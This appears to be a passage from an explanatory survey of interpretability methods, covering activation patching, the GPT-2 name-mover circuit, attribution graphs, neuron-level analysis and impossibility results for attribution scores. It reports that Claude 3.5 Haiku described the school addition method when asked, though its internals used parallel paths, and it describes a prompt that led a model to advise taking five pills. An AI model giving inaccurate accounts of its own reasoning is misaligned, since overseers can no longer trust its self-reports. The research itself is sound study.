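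For example, suppose a network can multiply whole numbers, and two people try to explain how it works out 12 × 15. One thinks it adds up fifteen 12s. The other thinks it works out 12 × 10 and 12 × 5 and adds the results. Both procedures give 180 and would give the right answer for any pair of whole numbers, so both are behaviourally faithful. But the first passes through 24 and 36 on the way, and the second through 120 and 60. We would have to examine the activations to find out whether either is explanatorily faithful.

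An explanation can match a network's computation exactly and still not be a good one. A list of every number the network computed would match exactly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that it would prove why the network produced its output. But it would be too long to understand and wouldn't identify the concepts the network had learned. A useful explanation leaves things out, and how much it can leave out depends on its purpose. Guaranteeing that a model is safe requires more precision than making a rough change to its behaviour.

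Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains a single ideal explanation of its own behaviour. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at layer after layer, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to be badly wrong. This argument is weaker if several explanations can pass the same tests, and their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), mentions two explanations of one model that both appeared valid.

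An explanation also has to establish what the activations represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding. For some activations in the writer's network to represent the year 1932, the year must be readable from them. The network must use that information, so removing it should make the answers worse. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the year, so inserting them while the network processes a prompt about another year should make it more likely to answer "1932" by mistake. Testing the last two conditions requires changing activations.

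### Activation patching

A researcher could use activation patching to study how the writer chose "1932", as follows:

1. Take the original prompt, x, and make a copy, x′, in which the second passage gives 1935 as the opening year.
2. Run the network on x′ and save its activations.
3. Run the network on x, but replace one activation, a, with its value from the x′ run. Let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
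4. Measure how far the network's preference for "1932" over "1935" has fallen.
5. Repeat this for other layers and positions in the text.

If m is the measure of preference, the effect of the activation is

effect(a) = m(x) − m(x; a ← a(x′)).

Researchers often use the logit difference as m. A logit is a token's score before the network converts scores to probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a difference of 0 means the tokens are equally likely. Suppose the logit difference is normally 4, and patching one layer's output at one position reduces it to 0.5. The effect is 3.5, so most of the logit difference in favor of "1932" depends on what that layer adds at that position.

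The formula has the same form as a leave-one-out score, with the activation from x′ as the reference state. But the prompt stays the same, and the change is made inside the network. Each patch gives only one score, so to get an explanation, researchers have to combine many patches and work out what the network's parts do and how they affect one another.

### A circuit in GPT-2 small

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) does this for GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It studies how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

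A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, remove any that appear twice, and output the one that is left. To test whether the model does something like this, Wang and colleagues replaced activations with those from sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. They used path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the new activation affects only selected later parts of the network. This separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads.

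They started at the output and worked backwards:

- **Name mover heads** have the largest direct effect in favour of the right name. They usually attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When the researchers calculated what these heads would write if they attended to a particular name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
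- **S-inhibition heads** stop the name movers from attending to "John". When the researchers patched these heads' effect on the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".
- **Duplicate token heads and induction heads** detect that "John" has appeared before. They pass on the position of the first "John", and the S-inhibition heads use it to direct the name movers elsewhere.

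The S-inhibition heads also pass on the name "John" itself, but the position has a larger effect. Wang and colleagues compare the position signal to a pointer in a computer program, which gives the location of information instead of a copy of it. A prompt-level score could show that the second "John" matters to the answer, but not that the network passes on a position.

Unexpectedly, the circuit also includes two heads that consistently work against the right name. When the researchers disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads that hadn't done that job before took over. Testing the original name movers this way would make them look almost unimportant, for the same reason that three agents that all give the same answer have leave-one-out scores of 0.

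The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, Wang and colleagues disabled the heads outside it. They first set these heads' outputs to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that may disrupt later layers, and the results were noisy. They then replaced the outputs with averages from the sentences with unrelated names, which preserve the grammar but not the information needed to choose the right name.

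The first test was faithfulness, measured by |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M the whole model and C the circuit. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. This test measures behavioural faithfulness because it compares only outputs.

Passing this test doesn't show that a circuit includes all the heads involved. A smaller circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that make the right name less likely, but its faithfulness error was only 0.1, so it matched the model's output more closely than the full circuit did.

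The second test was completeness. If a network has two identical circuits and needs only one of them, an explanation that includes just one could be perfectly faithful. To detect this, the researchers disabled the same set of heads, K, in both the circuit and the full model, and measured

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|.

This difference should be small for every K. It was small when they chose K at random or disabled a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst sets by adding one head at a time, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The smaller circuit did about as badly on that version and also failed the easier ones.

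The third test was minimality, which checks that every head in the circuit is needed. For each head v, the researchers looked for a set K such that removing v after K still made a large difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|.

Removing K first prevents backup heads from hiding v's contribution. Removing each head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, so none was irrelevant, though some contributed very little.

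Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. Since the model relies on detecting repeated names, they repeated "Mary" as well by adding a sentence about her. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead reduced this to 0.4%, so the extra length wasn't the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing about the circuit.

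Even this detailed account has gaps. Each layer of GPT-2 also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the numbers at each position separately. The researchers didn't study what the MLPs do, but the model couldn't perform the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer. They also didn't find out what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". The circuit is mechanistic in Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow sense because it identifies causes among the network's intermediate activations, but it doesn't meet the stricter requirement to explain the whole path from input to output.

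### Causal abstraction

The three-step procedure for choosing a name doesn't mention heads or layers, so it needs a precise connection to the network before anyone can test it. Causal abstraction provides one. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe it as the theory that a simpler causal model can be a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. A researcher first matches each variable in the simple model, such as "the repeated name", to a set of activations. Changing the variable should then have the same effect as patching the activations. If H is the simple model, Z one of its variables, M the network and A the matching activations, then

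H(x; Z ← Z(x′)) = M(x; A ← A(x′))

should hold for all the pairs of prompts x and x′ that the explanation covers, where H and M stand for the chosen answer. For example, suppose x repeats "John" and x′ repeats "Mary". Moving Z from x′ to x makes the simple procedure remove "Mary" and answer "John", so patching A should make the network answer "John" too. If it doesn't, either the procedure is wrong or the researcher has matched the variable to the wrong activations. This is a more demanding test than comparing outputs on ordinary prompts, because it checks the intermediate steps, but it still lets the explanation omit most of the network's details.

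### Attribution graphs

Patching one part at a time takes too long in a large model, which may have millions of parts of interest. Attribution graphs replace most of the patches with a faster approximation. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scores individual neurons. A neuron here is a unit in an MLP that computes one activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the network's running total.

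Let T be the sum of the logits of the five likeliest next tokens. A neuron with activation a gets the score

α = a × ∂T/∂a,

where the second term is the gradient, or how fast T changes when a changes slightly. If T changed in exact proportion to a, this score would equal the fall in T from setting a to zero. It is therefore an estimate of a leave-one-out score for a neuron, and one backward pass through the network provides the gradients for all the neurons at once.

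The method keeps neurons whose scores exceed 0.5% of T. It then scores the links between them similarly, producing a graph that leads from the words of the prompt through the neurons to the possible next tokens. Before calculating gradients, it treats the network's nonlinear operations as multiplications by constants. The constants come from the prompt, so the network's outputs on that prompt stay the same.

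One well-studied graph covers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The network first identifies the state as Texas, then its capital as Austin, and several groups of researchers have found similar steps in different models. Prompt-level attribution would show that "Dallas" and "capital" matter, but it couldn't score "Texas" because that word isn't in the prompt. The graph shows this intermediate step inside the network.

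These graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do, because Arora and colleagues' method treats attention weights as fixed. A graph may show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the heads attended to "Dallas". In the GPT-2 circuit, the method would miss the main role of the S-inhibition heads, which affect the answer by changing where other heads attend. Other researchers have begun to study how attention weights arise, but Arora and colleagues haven't yet done so for neurons.

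The threshold also removes neurons with small scores, though many small effects can add up to a large one. The scores are only estimates, and can be wrong when a neuron's effect isn't proportional to its activation, so researchers have to check a graph by changing the neurons and observing the output. The graph also doesn't describe what the neurons do, which researchers used to work out by hand.

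### Automatic descriptions

*ADAG*, which appeared in April 2026, automates this last step. For each neuron, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the activation and how much the activation contributed to each possible next token. It groups neurons with similar scores, and a language model writes descriptions of each group. A second language model tries to predict the group's scores from a description alone. The more closely its predictions correlate with the real scores, the better the description.

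Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's on eight groups of neurons from the Dallas question. For the words that activate a group, the average correlation was 0.77 for the language model's descriptions and 0.78 for the expert's. For a group's effects on the output, it was 0.81 for the language model's and 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison favored the language model because the researchers used the best of its 20 attempts at each description.

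They also tested the groups directly by switching them off. Llama 3.1 8B normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a group associated with capital city names made "Texas" the most likely answer, at 93.4%. Both results fit the two-step account, though switching off most other groups had little effect on the most likely answers.

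The researchers then studied a prompt that sometimes leads the same model to give dangerous medical advice. The user calls the model's advice "ridiculous" and says they are in a hurry, have five pills left over from breakfast and can't remember which to take next. In some responses, the model recommends taking all five. The table shows how often it gave harmful advice after the researchers switched off or doubled the activations of some groups of neurons.

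| Group of neurons (automatic label) | Harmful answers when off | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| No change to any group | 28% | 28% |
| "Pills safety redirect" | 88% | 20% |
| "Ridiculous-to-introductory" | 12% | 90% |
| "Medication safety deflection" | 0% | 38% |
| "Urgent medication reminders" | 0% | 52% |

The first two groups behaved as their labels suggest, but the group labelled "medication safety deflection" didn't. Harmful answers disappeared when it was switched off, though they should have become more common if the group steered the model away from dangerous advice. Arora and colleagues think the group labelled "urgent medication reminders" mainly helps the model follow instructions in general. The experiments show that the neurons affect the answers, but also that a plausible label can misdescribe how they do so.

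The study also relied on prompt-level evidence. Earlier researchers had rewritten parts of the prompt in about 150 ways and found that the rate of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5%. Arora and colleagues made a graph for each version and looked for groups of neurons whose scores rose and fell with that rate. The prompt changes showed which wording mattered, and the graphs identified neurons that the wording might act through. Arora and colleagues could then change those neurons without changing the prompt.

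### The return to individual neurons

For several years, many researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong parts to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) argued that neurons aren't natural units for human understanding, because many seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things. A common explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. This adds a possible source of error, because an explanation that uses those features is only as faithful to the model as the autoencoder is.

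Recent work has made neurons look more promising. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. *ADAG* builds on this result.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped develop the original case for superposition and now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%.

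Cammarata proposes that neurons often branch out into related concepts as they learn. One neuron, for example, first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Someone who saw only the final result might think the neuron mixed unrelated things. He presents all this as a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and says the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

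Shone and Dunlap reached a related conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026). They examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can still make the same contribution in response to unrelated subjects. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

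Researchers have found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, so making a model get a fact wrong typically requires changing many of them. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still follow how the model recalls the fact.

Readable neurons would make the parts of a mechanism easier to label, but there may be too many parts for anyone to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. One test kept only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in selected parts of a Qwen model for each token. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by just 2.9%.

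*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the larger models have many more neurons. So even if each neuron were easy to describe, a complete explanation of a single token might still get longer as models grow.

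Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful without a complete explanation. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Changing neurons steered models about as well as methods that require training. They also tested methods of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of these methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a test based only on the model's answers could easily miss the difference.

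## Can different mechanisms produce the same scores?

Different mechanisms can produce exactly the same prompt-level scores. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values depend only on a system's inputs and outputs, so two systems that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however they work inside. This is the main argument against inferring a mechanism from the scores. Even systems that behave differently can share scores, because a handful of scores summarises many possible results.

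### Implementation invariance

Some researchers want scores to ignore the mechanism. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced Integrated Gradients, a method for scoring a network's inputs. They argued that every such method should satisfy a condition they called implementation invariance: if two networks give equal outputs for every input, they must get identical scores. In symbols, if f(x) = g(x) for every input x, then

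φᵢ(x; f) = φᵢ(x; g)

for every part i and every input x.

Their reason is that attribution means assigning credit for an output to the inputs, and that definition doesn't include how the network computes the output. A network often has more weights than it needs, so training can produce two different sets of weights that compute the same function. They consider it undesirable for the scores to depend on which set training produced. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states the condition more directly, requiring scores to depend only on the mapping from inputs to outputs.

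Integrated Gradients shows that a method can use a network's internals and still reveal nothing about its mechanism. The method starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input x. Along the way, it adds up the gradients of the output F for each input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). Software calculates the gradients by working backwards through the network's layers, but the gradients depend only on the function F, so any other network that computes F would have the same ones.

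Some methods, such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), violate the condition. LRP works backward from the output, using fixed rules to divide it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the inputs. Two equivalent networks with different layers can therefore get different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a defect, but someone interested in the mechanism might not. However, a score that changes with the implementation doesn't necessarily describe the mechanism.

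Scores computed from text alone always satisfy the condition if the reference states and the measure are the same, because their formulas contain only v(S), the result when the parts in S are present. If the outputs are random, the two systems must have the same probability of giving each output.

This guarantee doesn't extend to systems that are merely similar. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied models that differ only in their random training seed. When two inputs carry nearly the same information, one model may rely on the first and another on the second, with about the same accuracy. The ranking of inputs was unstable in this way in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Likewise, when several passages give the same date, two writers in the bridge pipeline could rely on different passages and both achieve 80%.

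Two attribution methods can also give different scores for the same system. The function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, along which x₁ is the smaller number, so it gives x₁ the whole change of 1 and x₂ nothing. The Shapley value changes one number at a time and averages the results over both orders. In each order, the output rises only when the second number changes, so each number gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". The methods divide the credit by different rules, and neither division describes steps inside the system.

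### Two systems with identical scores

Suppose a system outputs 1 only if inputs A and B are both present. For example, A could be a passage that gives a surprising date, B an instruction to trust the passages, and an output of 1 could mean that the model answers with that date. Here are two ways to build such a system:

- **System 1** counts the inputs. It calculates s = A + B and outputs 1 if s is at least 2.
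- **System 2** uses B as a switch. It sets a gate g = B. If g is 1, it passes A through to the output, and otherwise it outputs 0.

| A | B | s in system 1 | g in system 2 | Output of both systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Removing either input from the last row changes the output from 1 to 0, so both inputs have a leave-one-out score of 1 in both systems. In the Shapley calculation, the input added second gets all the credit. Each input is second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5 in both systems. Any formula that uses only the last column of the table gives both systems the same scores.

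Activation patching can. Save the hidden variable from the run where both inputs are present, which is s = 2 in system 1 and g = 1 in system 2. Then insert it into each of the other runs:

| Run that receives the saved value | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input present | 1 | 0 |
| Only A present | 1 | 1 |
| Only B present | 1 | 0 |

In system 1, the hidden variable alone determines the output, so inserting s = 2 always produces 1. In system 2, opening the gate has no effect unless A is present to pass through it. The experiment needs a run without A to distinguish the systems, because patching a run with A present would produce 1 in both.

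The two systems give the same outputs for the four inputs in the table, but their different mechanisms can produce different outputs for other inputs. Suppose the prompt contains two copies of the passage and no instruction, so that A = 2 and B = 0. System 1 calculates s = 2 and outputs 1, but the gate in system 2 stays closed, so it outputs 0. Someone could predict this difference from the mechanisms without running either system, but not from the scores. Two systems get the same on/off scores whenever their outputs match on the combinations tested, which is a much weaker condition than matching on every possible input.

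The mechanism also matters to anyone who wants to change the system from the inside. Fixing the hidden variable at its highest value makes system 1 always output 1, but makes system 2 output the value of A.

### Different behaviour with the same scores

The two systems at least behave the same way on the four inputs. Shapley values can also be identical for systems that don't:

| System | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley values | Leave-one-out scores |
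|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Needs either input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| Adds their effects | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

An engineer could safely remove one input from the second system but not from the first, and can't tell from the Shapley values which system they have. Leave-one-out scores distinguish these three systems. In other cases, though, different mechanisms can produce the same leave-one-out scores, because these scores ignore what happens when several parts are missing.

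Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a much more general result about what scores reveal. It covers every method that satisfies two conditions:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline: Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where X comes from the baseline.
- **Linearity.** If the model simply adds up separate functions of its inputs, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, then the score of each input is the score it would get from its own function alone.

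Integrated Gradients satisfies both, and so does SHAP, a widely used method that applies Shapley values to a model's inputs.

The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how a model would respond to a change in one input. They might ask, for example, whether raising the input slightly would raise or lower the output. They have two possible behaviours in mind and use the scores to decide between them. A good test must have high sensitivity (recognising the second behaviour when it is there) and high specificity (not reporting it when the first is there). The theorem states that, for any test based only on such scores,

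specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gets 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer gets 1 on one and 0 on the other. By the theorem, then, the scores can't guarantee better results than guessing.

Suppose a pipeline retrieves ten passages and answers 80% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% when it retrieves none. The passages together get a score of 0.3. The success rate could have risen by 3 percentage points with each passage, in which case an eleventh would raise it to 83%. Or it could have reached 90% at five passages and then fallen by 2 points with each further one because the extra text was distracting, in which case an eleventh would lower it to 78%. The score is 0.3 in both cases because it compares ten passages with none, but an engineer deciding whether to add a passage wants to compare ten with eleven.

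Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this trick by proving that, for any behaviour near the current input and any score, some model has both. The model behaves as required near that input, and its outputs elsewhere vary so that the total equals the chosen score.

This requires two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range of interest. The formal proof covers continuous inputs, but according to the paper, the same argument works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that bend in this way. Neural networks of moderate size meet this assumption. If the class contained only straight-line functions, the scores would identify the behaviour.

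The theorem gives no guarantee across a whole class of models, but scores could still work well for the networks people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They used scores to predict whether raising an input would be better than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that measure only the effect of small changes, such as plain gradients, sometimes did much better on the tabular data but not on the images. The networks were small and none was a language model, so the results don't show how often prompt-level scores mislead, but they do show that the failures also occur in trained networks.

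An input can score zero because its effects cancel out, but a score near zero is commonly misread as a sign that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew this conclusion about rules for admitting patients.

### Parts that are only on or off

Most prompt-level attribution doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. A sentence is either in the prompt or not, so it has no neighbourhood of slightly different values. *ContextCite* also doesn't satisfy completeness, since its weights need not add up to the total effect. But Shapley values can mislead even when every part is either included or left out.

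Suppose a pipeline contains a small model, A, and a large model, B. Alone, A answers 40% of the questions correctly and B answers 80%. When both are present, the code always uses A's answer because it arrives first. The success rates are then:

- v(none) = 0
- v(A) = 0.4
- v(B) = 0.8
- v(A and B) = 0.4

If A joins first, it raises the success rate by 0.4. If it joins second, it lowers the rate from 0.8 to 0.4. Its Shapley value is therefore ½ × 0.4 + ½ × (−0.4) = 0. But removing A from the full pipeline would double the success rate to 0.8. B has a Shapley value of 0.4, equal to the full pipeline's success rate, even though removing B would not change that rate.

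In this case the leave-one-out scores, −0.4 for A and 0 for B, correctly measure the effect of removing one model because they don't average over other pipelines. Caraker and colleagues also cite Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), who found that SHAP can rank inputs' importance incorrectly for functions with binary inputs.

### What more queries can recover

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then testing it directly. For example, a developer deciding whether to add an eleventh passage can run the pipeline with eleven and see whether the extra passage helps, rather than rely on a general-purpose score.

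They also show how many queries such an experiment may need. Suppose someone wants to know whether varying an input within some range ever changes the output noticeably. They try n random values, and each has a probability q of revealing the change if there is one. The probability of finding it is then

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 0.1, 22 queries find the change about 90% of the time. The probability q depends on how steep the function can be, because a steeper function can rise and fall again within a narrower range. The number of evaluations needed also grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. In an example from the paper, detecting whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 evaluations. That is feasible for a small image classifier, but very expensive for a pipeline that calls a large model several times per evaluation.

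Interaction scores recover some of the information that separate scores lose. For two parts, the interaction is

I = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none).

The interaction is 1 for the system that needs both inputs, −1 for the one that needs either, and 0 for the one that adds their effects. For the pipeline with the small and large models, it is −0.8, a clear sign that the models interfere with each other. With two parts, we can reconstruct the whole table of results from the Shapley values and the interaction. If v(none) is 0, for example, then v(A) is A's Shapley value minus I/2. With more parts, a full reconstruction needs an interaction score for every group of parts, which takes about as many numbers as the table contains.

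But even a complete table contains only outputs. Systems 1 and 2 both have an interaction of 1 because their results are the same in all four rows. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) introduces Integrated Hessians, which extends Integrated Gradients to pairs of inputs. It requires interaction scores, too, to be the same for any two networks that compute the same function. The paper criticises an earlier method because it examines a network's first layer. Two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers, so that method could give them different interactions.

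Testing a wider range of inputs can reveal more than combining the same results in new ways. For example, the prompt with two copies of the passage would distinguish systems 1 and 2 without anyone looking inside them. Queries can rule out any mechanism that predicts the wrong output for some input. Even a single leave-one-out score can do this, because if removing a passage changes the answer, any mechanism in which that passage has no path to the answer must be wrong. Queries can't distinguish mechanisms that predict the same output for every input, and since no one can test every prompt, many mechanisms that predict different outputs will also remain possible. Mechanistic evidence can have a similar problem, since more than one circuit may pass the same tests, but it rules out possibilities that outputs alone can't.

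### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

A language model could reach the right answer to an addition problem in several ways. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) considers how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59 without writing any steps. The model could have memorised a table of sums, or it could use the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

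Using an attribution graph, the researchers instead found two paths that work in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other computes its last digit exactly. Combining a result of about 92 with a last digit of 5 gives 95. The second path relies on features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers also tested these features on a text where the model had to work out a year of publication. When they replaced the features with ones for two numbers ending in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if these features determine the last digit.

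Prompt-level scores couldn't have revealed this. Suppose we measure the number the model outputs and remove a digit by replacing it with 0. Removing the 3 lowers the answer by 30, and removing the 6, the 5 and the 9 lowers it by 6, 50 and 9. The Shapley values equal these leave-one-out scores because the effects add up. Any procedure that adds correctly would get the same four scores, including the memorised table, the school method and the two parallel paths. Carrying the 1 gets no score, even in the procedure that does it.

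Asking the model doesn't reveal which method it used either. When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the school method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations but had to develop its own way of doing it. The school method is a correct way to add, so Claude's explanation would convince anyone who checked only whether the method gave the right answer.

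In the question about Dallas, too, a model that had memorised "Austin" could depend on the same words as one that first identified Texas. When the researchers replaced Claude's features for Texas with those for California, its answer changed to "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if Claude had only memorised the question and its answer.

Anthropic acknowledges that the method behind these findings captures only a fraction of the network's computation, even on short prompts, and that its tools may have produced some of what it found. Following the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words also took people several hours.

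Another difficulty with the parallel paths is that a model may have no single mechanism for a task. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue from a range of mechanistic studies that language models typically produce outputs through many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. Several combinations of these may each be enough for the same task, without any one mechanism being essential. A model can therefore reach a right answer through unreliable shortcuts, or give a wrong one because other mechanisms outweighed a sound procedure.

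The philosophers Queloz and Beckmann think this matters for deciding when to trust a model. Their example is a doctor who consults a model about an unusual case. Two models could each score 95% on a test of medical diagnosis, one by following how diseases cause symptoms and the other by relying on superficial cues. The doctor can't tell from the score which model to trust on a case unlike those in the test. To rely on more varied tests, she would need to know which cases are relevantly similar to this one, and that depends on the diagnosis she is trying to make. This difficulty remains even if such tests would eventually expose the superficial model.

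### Small changes to a prompt

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues compared what happens inside a model when a prompt changes slightly (*Prompt PerturbAItions*, May 2026). They added one irrelevant word to the end of each of 900 questions about science, mathematics and general knowledge. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or insulting to various degrees. They measured the accuracy of seven models and made attribution graphs for three small ones.

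Random words lowered the average accuracy of all seven models, though the drop wasn't statistically significant for one of them. For Gemma-2-2B, accuracy fell from 24.4% to 15.7% with a random word and to 15.6% with a highly insulting one, so the two kinds of words have almost the same score by this measure. But in the example questions, the random word most strongly activated a feature for words like "banana", while the insulting word most strongly activated a feature for swear words.

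This is weaker evidence than the addition case that the mechanisms differ. Different words naturally activate different features, and the researchers didn't change those features to see whether they caused the mistakes. Both kinds of words may have reduced accuracy by disrupting some later step in the same way.

Shimgekar and colleagues also looked for a general pattern by dividing the features into "core" ones, whose activations varied least between versions of a question, and "variant" ones, whose activations varied most. On the science questions, a random word raised the average activation of the variant features by 155% and their influence on the answer by 55%. The activation and influence of the core features fell, but not significantly. The researchers suggest that irrelevant words may redirect computation away from stable reasoning.

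The data don't fully support that interpretation. The researchers chose the variant features because their activations changed a lot, so the selection itself partly explains the large change in activation. Influence is a better test because it wasn't used to select the features, but its changes differed little between groups. Across all the questions, influence changed by an average of 40% for core features, 45% for randomly chosen features and 49% for variant features. On the general-knowledge questions, it changed less for variant features than for core ones.

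The loss of accuracy also depended on how the models had to answer. The main tests allowed only one token, but when the models could write freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant. An engineer who scored the word "banana" could get very different results under the two conditions, even with the same model and question.

### Explaining failures on benchmarks

If different mechanisms can produce equal scores, one response is to use scores that depend on what happens inside the network. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (April 2026), Tan, Zhang and colleagues tested how often this helps by examining failures on four benchmarks, which covered instruction following, agentic tool use, mathematics and programming. They point out that similar mistakes can have different internal causes. A model may give too little weight to a relevant word, give too much to an irrelevant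 one, or have a bias that doesn't come from the prompt.

For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and for another token that would have put the model back on course. They then explained the difference between the two tokens' logits,

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(better token),

using AttnLRP, a version of LRP adapted to language models. The method works backwards through the layers and divides Δℓ among the words of the prompt and the activations in between. It therefore belongs to the family that Sundararajan and colleagues criticised for depending on the implementation. Its scores for the words of the prompt look like prompt-level attribution, but they require access to the network.

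In one case, the user asked for an itinerary without commas, but the small model Qwen3-0.6B used a comma anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against writing a comma, but its score showed that it didn't, although it did in Qwen3-4B, a larger model from the same family. Tan and colleagues found that giving too little weight to relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

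The researchers could apply the method only to failures where they found a suitable pair of tokens, which were 17.0% of the agent failures, 19.6% of the programming failures, 20.8% of the instruction failures and 40.7% of the mathematics failures. Most of the excluded agent and instruction failures had no single replacement token that led to a correct answer. This seriously limits the method's use in pipelines, where a failure may build up over many steps.

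In 23 of the 57 suitable failures from the three non-agent benchmarks, the scores for the words of the prompt didn't help explain the failure. The researchers then made attribution graphs, which sometimes helped. For example, one model had to begin its answer with a pair of angle brackets but wrote "First" instead. The prompt scores showed strong influences in both directions and didn't explain why it wrote "First". The graph showed that the influence of the brackets rose sharply at layer 16 and overtook that of "First", but several later layers then added more support for "First".

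Deciding whether a set of scores explains a failure also involves judgement. Two annotators initially agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88% of a set of programming failures.

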